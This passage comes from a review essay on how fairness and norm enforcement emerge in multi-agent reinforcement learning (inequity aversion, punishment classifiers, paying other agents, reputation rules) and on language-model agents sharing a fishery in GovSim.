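Here γ is the usual discount factor and λ sets how fast past rewards fade. Agent *i*, in a group of *N*, then learns from a subjective reward that compares these totals:

*u*ᵢ(*t*) = *r*ᵢ(*t*) − [α/(*N* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*e*ⱼ(*t*) − *e*ᵢ(*t*), 0) − [β/(*N* − 1)] Σⱼ max(*e*ᵢ(*t*) − *e*ⱼ(*t*), 0)

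*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, reduces the totals by 2.5% a step. At that rate, the greedy agent still has a total of about 15.5 on step 21 and its neighbour has 1, so the greedy agent is correctly counted as ahead.

The penalty reduces an agent's reward at every step until the totals level out, so α and β don't mean the same thing as in a one-off game. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, well below the average β of 0.33 estimated for people. At the same fading rate, an apple that puts an agent ahead of the other four reduces its reward by 0.05 on the first step, slightly less on the next, and about 2 in total if nobody catches up, while the apple itself adds only 1.

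### Cleaning a river and sparing an orchard

In the first game, Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only when the waste in a river some distance away is below a certain level. Waste keeps building up, and it starts each game above that level. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent earns more if another does the cleaning. This makes Cleanup a public goods game.

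The second game, Harvest, uses the orchard again, with different regrowth rates. An empty site has a 5% chance of regrowing an apple at each step if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if two are, 0.5% if one is, and no chance if none are.

In both games, agents can fine one another with a beam. When the beam hits, the sender loses 1 unit of reward and the target loses 50, a combined loss equal to the reward from 51 apples. A miss carries no penalty. Unlike the tag in the 2017 orchard, the fine leaves the target in play.

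Hughes and colleagues tested the two dislikes separately:

- **Dislike of being ahead.** In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents had this preference found a solution in which two of them consistently cleaned, and the group collected many more apples than selfish agents did. It worked only if most of the group had the preference. In Harvest, even five such agents did only slightly better than selfish ones.
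- **Dislike of being behind.** In Harvest, one such agent in a group of five was enough to make the orchard last, because it fined the agents that got ahead. But the fines wasted a great deal of what the group gained. In Cleanup, this preference didn't help.

An agent in Harvest can remove 50 units from another agent for each unit it gives up, whereas people in the laboratory experiments could usually remove two to four. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a lone enforcer with an α of 5 in a group of five would give up as much as 0.21 units to remove one unit from an offender, about ten times the 0.02 units required in Harvest. With the running totals, a fine is worthwhile once the target is three or four apples ahead. The finding that a single enforcer can protect the orchard may therefore depend heavily on the 50-to-1 ratio, which the designers chose.

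### Why each dislike suits a different game

An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can reduce its penalty for inequality by cleaning the river, because that makes apples grow for the others. Agents learn this quickly by trial and error. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine whoever is eating most, but the fined agent doesn't learn to clean the river and may just learn to avoid the agent that fined it.

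In Harvest, agents need to leave apples unpicked. Whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends on where the apples are, which changes constantly, so the penalty for being ahead is a noisy signal of overharvesting. A fine is a clearer signal because it arrives while the offender is overharvesting.

Hughes and colleagues also explain why dislike of being ahead has to be widespread. Suppose that in the short run a selfish agent earns *d*, a cooperative one earns a smaller amount *c*, and a share *s* of a large group cooperates. The group's average is *d* − *s*(*d* − *c*), so a selfish agent is ahead of the average by *s*(*d* − *c*) and receives a penalty of β times that lead. The penalty exceeds the *d* − *c* gained by being selfish when *s* is greater than 1/β. If β is effectively 2, because the penalty repeats over many steps, more than half the group must already be cooperating. If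 β is below 1, as in Fehr and Schmidt's original model, no share is large enough.

The penalty for inequality helps only if it arrives promptly. Overharvesting does its damage long after the agents eat the apples, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting the two. The penalty gives an earlier signal, while the agent is still misbehaving. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared, both for dislike of being ahead in Cleanup and for dislike of being behind in Harvest. This is good evidence that the preference helps partly by making the problem easier to learn, as well as by changing what the agents want.

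It is less clear that any of these groups had a fairness norm. An agent that dislikes being behind fines whoever has more, whether or not they broke a rule. In a separate two-player test, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other by luck, and the poorer agent could press a button to destroy whatever its neighbour hadn't yet eaten. Selfish agents didn't press it, since they had nothing to gain, but agents that disliked being behind did. In Harvest, the agents that get ahead are mostly the ones that overharvest, so fining whoever has more happens to punish mostly overharvesters.

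Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents that dislike being ahead are "quite exploitable", since a few selfish agents can live off their work. The preference also requires every agent to see everyone else's running total of rewards, and the designer has to choose α, β, how many agents dislike being behind and how many dislike being ahead.

### Larger groups and unequal agents

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retrained inequity-averse agents with PPO and compared them with selfish agents and with benevolent ones, whose reward rises with the others' average reward. They also tried inequity-averse agents that can't see anyone else's reward. Such an agent learns to predict its own reward, then estimates the others' rewards by applying that model to what it sees them doing. It also estimates each one's expected future reward.

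These are the averages over eight runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest:

| Agents | Cleanup, group total | Cleanup, worst-off agent | Harvest, group total | Harvest, worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Benevolent | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Inequity-averse, with estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

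The Cleanup result held up well, but in Harvest inequity aversion failed badly. The margin of error on the average of −1,935 is ±4,576, which is what one run near −15,500 and seven runs near zero would produce. A total of −15,500 takes about 300 fines in a single game. In the other runs the agents apparently harvested almost nothing, so they too did worse than selfish agents. The experiment shows that the 2018 result isn't robust, and that an agent's dislike of being behind can lead agents to fine each other repeatedly. It doesn't show that the 2018 result was wrong, because it differs from the original experiment in group size and learning method, among other things. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, inequity-averse agents were also among those whose harvest peaked and then fell.

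Larger groups also did worse in Cleanup. With three agents, inequity aversion raised the group's total from 373 to 820, but with seven it made almost no difference (345 against 313).

The benevolent agents collected the most apples in Cleanup but shared them least equally. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest of all earned nothing. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment (2025)* describes a similar split in a four-agent version, where agents trained for the group's total ended up with one monopolising the apples and another mainly cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples than the benevolent ones, but all five shared both the cleaning and the apples roughly equally.

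Agents that estimated future rewards did better than agents that could see the true rewards, because true rewards make a cleaner look worse off than it is. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing, so it appears to be far behind, even though apples are about to grow for it. Other agents with a strong dislike of being ahead then stop eating. Counting the cleaner's expected apples removes most of the apparent gap. But this worked only when agents could see the whole map. When each saw only its own surroundings, the estimates became misleading and cooperation collapsed.

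Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control in Harvest that rescaled each agent's own reward without taking the other agents' rewards into account. It raised the group's total from 211 to 302, and the worst-off agent did better with this control than with any of the social preferences. Some of the improvement in experiments like these may therefore come from changes to the learning problem that are unrelated to fairness.

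The agents described so far were identical. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) instead put ten agents in an orchard where five earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. They fell behind whatever they did, and the penalty for being behind was so large that they learned nothing useful, while the high earners took the remaining apples. With a related preference for equal rewards, the low earners learned to tag the high earners in particular, because tagging removed them and so narrowed the gap.

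Demir and colleagues addressed this by measuring each agent's running total against the lowest and highest totals that agent had reached so far. Two agents then count as equal if they are doing equally well by their own standards. They also let designers give more influential agents a stronger social preference, and had agents pass on estimates of one another's success instead of seeing everyone's rewards. The two groups then tagged less and cooperated more. But the new measure changes what counts as fair. If all ten agents pick the same number of apples, five of them earn three times as much as the others, yet the measure shows no inequality. That seems reasonable if the difference in earnings reflects need or ability, but less so if it is arbitrary, and the agents can't tell which it is.

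### Fair splits from self-interest

Designers may not always need to build fairness into agents. Some selfish learners reach equal splits in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of some money and a responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer should offer very little. People usually offer 40–50% and often reject offers below 20%.

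In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Q-learners play this game up to 100 million times. The proposer could offer 30%, 50% or 80%, and the responder chose one of the same figures as the lowest offer it would accept. When the agents were rewarded only for the money they earned, each chose 50% about 85% of the time and 30% most of the rest of the time.

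The researchers then gave each agent a second Q-table, which recorded a bonus whenever both players earned the same amount. As the agents gave this table more weight, fair offers rose to nearly 100%. Responders behaved less predictably. At moderate weights, many were willing to accept 30%, apparently because proposers now offered 50% anyway and responders no longer needed to insist on it. Zhang and colleagues call these responders "forgiving", but a selfish proposer could exploit them by offering 30%. When agents considered only fairness, responders sometimes demanded 80% and got nothing, which still earned the bonus because both players received zero.

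Earlier work explains how fair splits can arise among agents that care only about money. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Decoding fairness* that a responder stuck with low offers eventually tries holding out for half. The pair then settles on equal shares if the proposer gives in, or on the unfair split if the responder gives up. Equal splits became common only if agents learned slowly and put a high value on future rewards. They were also less common when the low offer was closer to an equal share. With a low offer of 10%, nearly all choices were fair, but with a low offer of 45% only about half were, presumably because the responder had little to gain by holding out.

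*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm (2026)* concludes from such studies that an agent's own incentives are enough for fairness to emerge. This is plausible for bargaining but doesn't carry over easily to a shared resource. In bargaining, a responder can immediately veto an unfair offer, leaving the proposer with nothing. A fisher on the lake can't veto a neighbour's large catch. Fishing less leaves more for the neighbour, and fishing more damages the stock for all five fishers.

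### Evolving the preference

Wang and colleagues tested whether a preference that works in Cleanup and Harvest could evolve. They gave each agent in a population of 50 a small neural network that turned everybody's running totals into an extra reward. Agents learned by trial and error within each game. Over a longer period, copies of the more successful networks, with small random changes to their weights, replaced the less successful ones.

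When each agent had its own reward network and met random partners, the networks evolved to be selfish. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without one, which ended up earning about zero. Evolutionary theory predicts this, since an agent whose preferences make it clean the river earns less than partners who leave the cleaning to it.

Two changes produced cooperation. One was to match agents with partners who had recently been about as cooperative as they were, so that cooperators mostly met cooperators. This requires an honest signal of who cooperates, which the experimenters supplied. The other was to give all five agents in a game the same reward network and select those networks by the group's total reward, while still selecting the rest of each agent by its individual reward. These groups did as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed agents, even with random partners.

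Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm that spreads because the groups that hold it do well. The analogy is fair, but the set-up removes the hardest part of the problem, because every agent in a game has the same preference and a cooperative group never has to deal with a selfish member. The designer no longer picks α and β, but still decides that preferences spread according to how much they benefit the group.

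The two games also produced different preferences. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, they needed a more complicated combination, with weights of opposite sign. This fits the split that Hughes and colleagues found, and suggests that a preference evolved in one environment may not work in another. The agents still had perfect knowledge of everyone's rewards.

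### Other definitions of fairness

Designers can also build in standards other than equality. The philosopher John Rawls argued that unequal arrangements should give priority to those who benefit least. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) turned this principle into a reward in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*. Their agents gain 0.4 when an action improves the well-being of whoever is worst off, and lose 0.4 when they pass up a chance to do so.

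They trained groups of four agents that pick berries, eat them to stay healthy or throw them to one another. In one version each agent had its own plot and some plots grew more berries than others. The table compares the Rawlsian agents with ordinary learners in that version, where well-being depends on health and on berries in hand:

| Measure | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
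| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Berries eaten | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

Total well-being rose by 16% along with fairness, but the increase in berries eaten wasn't statistically significant. Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents share it. The Rawlsian groups developed more norms of giving, such as throwing a berry when the agent's own health is good and a neighbour is doing badly.

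These results are weak evidence about protecting a commons, however, because a new berry grows whenever an agent eats one. The agents can't exhaust the supply, so their only problem is how to distribute it. The comparison also slightly favours the Rawlsian agents. To avoid giving them more reward overall, the researchers cut their reward for eating a berry from 1 to 0.8 but left the reward for throwing one at 0.5, which makes throwing relatively more attractive even without the Rawlsian bonus.

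Fairness reduced performance more in a simulated hospital. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fair-PPO, which adds a two-part penalty to ordinary PPO to reduce the gap between patients with and without a mobility impairment. One part is the difference between the two groups' average rewards in the last game, and the other is the difference between their expected average rewards from now on. The designer sets a weight for each.

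Three agents ran the hospital, assigning escorts, wards and doctors to 300 patients a day. La Malfa and colleagues compared Fair-PPO with ordinary PPO and with two earlier fairness methods, FEN and SOTO:

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in reward between patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, more weight on expected rewards | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, more weight on past rewards | 68.7 | 5.31 |
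| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

Putting more weight on expected rewards narrowed the gap by 3% with almost no drop in the number of patients treated. Putting more weight on past rewards narrowed it by 22%, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. A third setting, with a small weight on both, slightly widened the gap. SOTO left a larger gap than any version of Fair-PPO in the table but treated more than twice as many patients. Many people, including some of the impaired patients, would probably prefer that hospital.

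La Malfa and colleagues also tested the methods on a berry-growing game in which half the agents could move only every second turn. Fair-PPO again reduced the gap between fast and slow agents but also lowered total reward. Its fairest agents spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps others. FEN produced the smallest gap, but its agents concentrated on eating and eventually ran out of berries.

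## Simulated agents that punish one another

Inequity-averse agents respond to unequal rewards rather than to broken rules. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, describes agents that learn something closer to a norm. These agents start with no preference about who gets what. They learn to predict which behaviour the group will punish by observing its punishments, and they receive a small reward for punishing the same behaviour.

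### Learning a rule from who gets punished

The agents can punish one another by firing a beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, a public record shows every agent what the situation looked like and whether the first agent fired. Not firing counts as approval. Unlike in Hughes and colleagues' experiment, the agents' rewards stay private.

Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes a picture of a situation *c* and outputs Ψ(*c*), the probability that the group would punish in that situation. For a batch of *M* opportunities, with *z* = 1 if the agent fired and *z* = 0 if it didn't, training reduces the loss

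*L* = (1/*M*) Σ [−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

The loss is small when the classifier gave a high probability to what actually happened. The prediction also sets a bonus, which the agent receives on top of its reward from the game:

- +α if it punishes and Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes and Ψ(*c*) is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't punish

In one of the two games, where agents plant berries, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4. These are different parameters from the α and β of inequity aversion.

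Suppose agent A comes within range of agent B, which has been eating berries without planting any. A's classifier estimates a probability of 0.8 that the group would punish B. A zaps B and gets the bonus of 0.2. B freezes for 25 steps and carries a mark. If another zap hits B before the mark fades, B loses 10 points and leaves the game for 25 steps.

A's shot also goes into the public record. A classifier that predicted 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 on this event, while one that predicted 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so training changes the second much more. If A's own classifier had predicted 0.3, firing would have reduced A's reward by 0.4.

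The bonus deals with second-order free-riding by making punishment slightly rewarding, but it doesn't specify what to punish. Early in training, agents fire almost at random, or because a rival is close to a berry. The classifiers learn whatever pattern this produces, and the bonus then strengthens it. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

### Three colours of berry

In the berry game, 16 agents share 384 sites that can grow red, green or blue berries, and any agent can replant a site in another colour. Berries grow faster when more sites share a colour, so a field of one colour yields three times as many berries as an even mix. Eight agents earn 2 points for a red berry, the other eight earn 2 for a green one, and all other berries earn 1. Planting takes time away from eating. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, so free-riders,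 which eat without planting, are easy to spot.

The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the group concentrates on removing one kind, so the agents have to agree on which kind to remove, and enough of them have to clean.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared agents with and without the classifier, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. With the classifier, the most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average, and groups in the cleaning game mostly settled on one pollutant. Group returns were also higher in both games, even after subtracting zap penalties. Agents with the classifier zapped about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how they used zaps.

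Individual runs differed widely. Some groups settled on blue, the colour no member preferred, and one run fell back into complete free-riding late in training. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. This fits Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any rule.

The blue outcome also shows a problem with measuring fairness by equality. If all the agents eat the same number of berries, a red field gives half of them twice as much reward as the rest and has an equality score of 0.83. A blue field has a perfect score of 1.00, though it leaves half the group worse off than a red field would and nobody better off. If agents eat whatever berries they come across, a blue field still gives the group more than twice as much total reward as an even mix. A bad norm can therefore be much better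 than none, so the group has little reason to abandon it.

### A rule that agents forget

The researchers also altered parts of the agents and ran each new version ten times in the cleaning game.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps in the cleaning game. When they let the classifiers keep learning, returns rose sharply and then quickly declined. They suggest two possible reasons. Agents may have started cleaning before the others stopped zapping them, so the classifiers learned to recommend punishing cleaners. Or, once free-riding became rare, the classifiers no longer received examples of it and stopped identifying it as behavior the group punished. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

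Agents that trained their classifiers only on punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents with no classifier but worse than agents with the public record. Their classifiers had fewer examples to learn from, so they probably captured the rule less accurately. Changing the size of the bonus and penalty made only a slight difference.

Freezing the classifier is a serious limitation when agents share a resource. A frozen classifier can still treat two situations differently if they look different, but its rule can't change when, for example, fish start to breed more slowly.

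The classifier also receives only a single frame, so it can only learn rules whose violations are visible in that frame. The designers made violations visible by having agents change colour. At first, agents kept recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free-riders, so the designers made agents less likely to turn grey once one colour dominated.

A limit on catches would be harder to learn this way. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment in which a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden norms, includes norms about how agents divide a contested resource. To follow these norms, the newcomer may have to track how much each agent has been allocated, which a single picture may not show.

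### A useful taboo and a pointless one

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed the rule in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey it. Eight agents forage among 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent gets only 1 point for every further berry. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

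An agent loses 20 points when it fires the beam, and its target loses 35. When the poisonous berry is taboo, an agent that eats it appears in a different colour to the others, though it can't see the change itself. Punishing a marked agent brings the punisher a net gain of 15 points, nearly as much as four berries, but the group still loses 20 points each time.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when it was taboo, and the group then ended up earning more, even after the losses from punishment. In a third condition, a harmless berry was also taboo, and this pointless rule temporarily raised the group's earnings further. Across 15 groups in each condition, the advantage was clearest in the fourth and fifth tenths of training. An earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), suggests that continuing losses from the useless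 rule may be one reason the advantage later disappeared.

The pointless rule helps because agents learn to enforce before they learn to comply. They first stop firing at unmarked agents, then get better at hitting marked ones, and only then start to avoid the taboo berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skills whatever the offence, so a second taboo provides more practice. Compliance doesn't transfer this way, because agents have to learn to recognise each forbidden berry. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one.

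Köster and colleagues checked this by placing trained agents in an otherwise empty room with either a poisonous berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos avoided the berry more and were quicker to punish the marked agent. Among the groups with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later, as expected (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39 and not statistically significant.

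The experiment's designers chose which berries were taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Köster and colleagues write, "We have not shown proof that punishment will evolve". The agents did learn from raw pixels how to find and hit offenders, and which berries to avoid. Berries were plentiful enough that agents didn't compete for them, so the experiment tests how agents learn to uphold a rule rather than how they come to share something scarce. The finding is still useful to designers, because members of a group that rarely breaks its important rules may get too little practice at enforcing them.

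### Paying others to cooperate

Agents can also reward cooperation instead of punishing defection. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent learns which of the others' actions to reward.

Simply adding a "give reward" action doesn't work well. Reinforcement learning links an action to the rewards that follow in the same game, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually over several games. A punisher that hopes to reform its target has the same problem. Yang and colleagues therefore train the payments separately:

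1. The agents play a game, and each pays the others according to its current payment rule.
2. Each agent updates its behaviour using its rewards from the game and the payments it received.
3. The agents play again with their updated behaviour.
4. Each agent changes its payment rule in the direction that would have increased its own game reward in the second game, minus a weighted cost for what it paid in the first.

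The fourth step requires an agent to know how the others learn, or to estimate this from what they see, do and earn.

The method worked well in a small game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent must give up 1 point to pull a lever so that the other can earn 10 by leaving through a door. The best possible total is 9, and the agents came close to it in 20 runs. Ordinary learners had negative totals. Agents with a simple "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied a lot between runs.

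Yang and colleagues also tested pairs of agents in Cleanup, with five runs. One agent became the cleaner, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and nearly as many as agents trained centrally to maximize the group's total. The rewards are an internal signal, and no apples change hands. The division of apples is therefore about as unequal as it can be, although the arrangement looks more like wages if the rewards are counted.

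Payments can also help one agent exploit another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, two agents that could pay each other learned to cooperate. When only one could pay, it learned to pay its partner to cooperate while it defected. Their combined score was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperated. Yang and colleagues say preventing such misuse is an open problem and recipients may need to be able to refuse payments.

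As with the classifiers, success seems to have led to forgetting. Partway through training, the agent collecting apples rewarded its partner much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later, when its partner had stopped missing, it began to reward misses as well. In Escape Room, agents kept rewarding the right actions as long as the others continued to explore and occasionally failed to cooperate. A group may therefore need some violations to remember its rules, although every violation harms the group.

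### Who pays for punishment

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, try to limit punishers' losses. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would harm it most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it more than an even share of the probability, and the most harmful actions bring the largest fines. If fines haven't reduced another agent's defections, the punisher fines it less often. Against an opponent programmed to always defect, the agents gradually punished less.

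In one of the four main games, 12 agents forage for berries worth 3 points each, and some of the agents can also pick forbidden berries worth 4. Picking a forbidden berry permanently reduces the value of the ordinary ones to 1 point. Groups using the adaptive method learned to avoid the forbidden berries and earned an average of 439 points over five runs. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one, the average was 61 points. Agents that merely had a punishment action available didn't learn to use it to stop the damage.

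The method doesn't really solve second-order free-riding, as its results in a public goods game show. Five agents each have a stake of 1, and contributions triple before the group shares them equally. An agent gains 0.4 by withholding its stake, so if the other four each fine it more than 0.1, it does better by contributing. In the simulations, every agent learned to contribute once the fine was at least 0.3, even if the punisher lost 1.4 by imposing it. A selfish agent wouldn't give up 1.4 to take 0.3 from someone else. These agents do because a fixed formula determines when they punish, so they can't learn to leave punishment to others.

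A bonus for punishing can go wrong too. Tang and colleagues tested a version of the classifier method in a game where two agents collect coins, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent. Both agents ended up punishing every action and collecting no coins. The bonus rule allows this because once both agents punish everything, each classifier predicts punishment everywhere and every punishment earns the bonus. Their version comes from a later paper than Vinitsky's, so the details may differ.

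It also matters whether victims or bystanders punish. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) found that populations cooperated more when bystanders punished than when victims did, and most of all when both could. But total reward was highest when only victims punished. Alsobay and colleagues saw a similar gap between cooperation and welfare in their experiments with people.

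Agents that write their own rules may never propose that one agent give something up to punish another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of simulated agents discussed and proposed rules in 30 runs. They suggested many penalties but never one of this kind, and they left every penalty to the simulation or an overseer. An evolutionary search over possible rules did produce punishment between agents.

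### Reputation

Withholding help is a cheaper way to punish. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, studied 50 Q-learners that met in pairs. A donor could give up 1 point to provide the other agent with 10. Every agent had a good or bad reputation, and the designers fixed the rule for updating it. These are the verdicts on the donor under four such rules:

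| Rule | Helps a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Image Score | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under Stern Judging, a donor that refuses to help an agent with a bad reputation saves a point and protects its own reputation, so it benefits from punishing. The rule also includes something like Axelrod's metanorm, because an agent that helps one with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation itself.

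Smit and Santos divided the population into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5, and measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. Over 50 runs per rule, Stern Judging produced high cooperation and fairness. Results were less reliable with Stern Judging within each group and Image Score between groups. Some populations still became fair and cooperative, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation. The agents and payoffs were the same, so the difference came from the rule for judging outsiders.

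The agents also had help with learning, because each agent credited any gift it received to the last thing it had done in a similar situation. This made it easier to learn that helping others benefits the helper. Reputation also works best when agents have something to withhold from one another. Fishers on the lake can't refuse fish to a neighbour with a bad reputation, so they would need some other benefit to withhold, such as help with repairs or access to a market.

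### What emerged and what designers supplied

The methods differ in which parts of a norm the agents had to find for themselves:

| Study | Source of the rule | Reason to enforce it | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The group's early behaviour | Designers' bonus | What the group punishes, and how to enforce and obey it |
| Köster and colleagues | Designers | Designers' reward | How to punish offenders and which berries to avoid |
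| Yang and colleagues | No shared rule | Each agent's own gain | What to pay for and when to cooperate |
| Tang and colleagues | No shared rule | Fixed formula | Which actions do harm and when to cooperate |
| Smit and Santos | Designers | Refusing saves a point | Whom to help |

Only Vinitsky and colleagues' agents developed a shared rule of their own, and they needed a bonus to enforce it. Yang and colleagues' agents each chose what to reward out of self-interest, without a common standard. None of the five studies shows agents developing both a shared rule and their own reason to enforce it.

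None of them tested whether agents would come to enforce fair shares of a resource that can run out, either. Tang and colleagues' game with forbidden berries comes closest, but its agents only have to prevent a harmful act, not decide how much each may take. On the lake, every ton a fisher catches does some harm to the others, so a network trained to detect harmful actions wouldn't necessarily set the limit at a fair or sustainable catch.

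The agents' reliance on a designer's bonus would matter most where different companies build them. If one company removed the bonus from its agent, that agent would save the time it spends punishing others and still benefit from their enforcement. Second-order free-riding would then return, this time among the companies.

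## Language-model agents in charge of a shared resource

Language models' training data includes text about quotas and overgrazed pastures, so they don't have to discover by trial and error that a fishery can run out. They can also propose a limit in plain English. The agents trained only on reward had neither advantage, and none of them developed both a shared rule and their own incentive to enforce it. Language models therefore seem more promising, but it is harder to tell where any norm they follow comes from.

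### GovSim's results in 2024

In GovSim, five agents running the same model fish a shared lake for up to twelve months. They talk after each month's harvest, so the first harvest takes place without any discussion. GovSim also has a scenario with a shared pasture and one in which five factories pollute a river, and all three scenarios use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude-3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison did not sustain it for the full year in any run. All of these models are now several generations old.

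Equality scores differed little between groups that sustained the resource and groups that exhausted it. Llama-3-70B scored 90.7 out of 100 for equality, but its groups used up the resource in the first month of every run. GPT-4o scored 94.4, and its groups lasted 9.3 months on average.

Conversation helped agents conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four most successful models, agents overused the resource by 22% more. Most of the talk was negotiating limits and sharing information. GPT-4-turbo, used to sort the messages, classified only about 1% as excusing or punishing a breach. Its labels matched a human reader's on 72% of a sample, and it may have counted some disapproval as negotiation, but these groups seem to have relied on agreement much more than on reproach. Their agreements were also fairly fragile, and fewer GPT-4o groups lasted the year when a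 selfish newcomer joined them.

The researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by about four months. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where asking "What if everybody does that?" is a test of whether an action is permissible. However, the sentence also gave the sustainable limit, so the agents didn't have to calculate it themselves.

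When the models had to choose a catch with no group to talk to, they chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Their scores on this test predicted how long their groups would last better than their scores on any other skill the researchers measured. Many of the failures in 2024 probably happened because the models didn't work out how much was too much, which is an easier problem to fix than greed.

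### Newer models on the lake

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. The models from the 2024 study got the same pass or fail results as before. GPT-4o's agents lasted the year but caught only 59% of what the lake could have supplied, so they were overcautious. Agents using DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, also lasted the year and caught 99.5%.

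The five GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tons in the first month, so their shares were perfectly equal but the resource collapsed immediately. With the warning sentence in memory, the same model got perfect scores for survival, efficiency and equality.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit of 10 tons. These groups lasted the full year in every run. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average. The lake survives about that long if one fisher takes 20 tons in the first month and everyone then keeps to 10, so these groups may have agreed on a limit that was already too high for the reduced stock. The DeepSeek-V3 groups must have fished below 10 tons for a while, or their lake would have collapsed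 too. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the first harvest depleted the lake so much that it hardly lasted beyond the first month.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models on a harsher lake, where an agent starves if it can't get 7 tons a month from its catch or its savings. In 40 runs, the agents could talk but not make laws. The fish lasted twelve months with at least one agent still alive in 72.5% of these runs, and the group survived the year without anyone starving in 52.5%.

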